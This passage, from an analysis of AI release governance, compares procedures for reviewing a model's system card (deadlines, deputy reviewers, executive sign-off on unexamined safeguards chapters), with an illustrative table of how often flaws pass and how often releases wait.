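| Earlier testing | The specialist may know the safeguards well, but hasn't checked the final text. Another rule must decide what happens | Which earlier versions outsiders tested, if the card includes this |
| Safety case | The claim that the safeguards work lacks a required check, so the release waits | The argument and its supporting evidence, if the company publishes them |

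Stopping the clock and testing earlier both give the reviewer a better chance of answering in time, but neither determines what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer. A company would have to combine them with one of the other rules.

One workable set of rules starts with a two-day check for missing files. If any are missing, the review clock stops until they arrive. On day five each specialist confirms that they have started, and a deputy takes over the chapter of anyone who hasn't. On day eight the reviewers and authors meet to discuss serious findings, as the FDA does near the end of its reviews. On day ten each reviewer records one of the three answers and names the results they checked. If the release decision depends on a chapter that nobody has examined, the release waits. Other unexamined chapters can go out with a notice that they weren't reviewed.

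The earlier model gives a rough idea of what the deputy adds. Suppose the safeguards chapter contains a serious flaw, the specialist examines the chapter 60% of the time, and a deputy who takes over examines it 90% of the time. Nobody signs a chapter unread, and τ is again 10.

| Procedure | Flaw passes | Release still waiting on day ten |
|---|---|---|
| Silent approval | 62% | 0% |
| Explicit approval, no deputy | 22% | 40% |
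| Deputy from day five, with five days to read | 44% | 4% |
| Deputy from day five, with ten days to read | 35% | 40% |

In the last row, 36 of the 40 percentage points are releases that wait only until day fifteen, when the deputy finishes. Explicit approval without a deputy passes the fewest flaws only because 40% of the cards are stuck unread. If somebody later reads those cards for ten days and signs whenever they find nothing, the total rises to about 37%.

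If the company can't or won't wait, a named executive could still release the model with the safeguards chapter unexamined. The executive would have to write down why, and the company would print that explanation in the system card beside the words "not examined".
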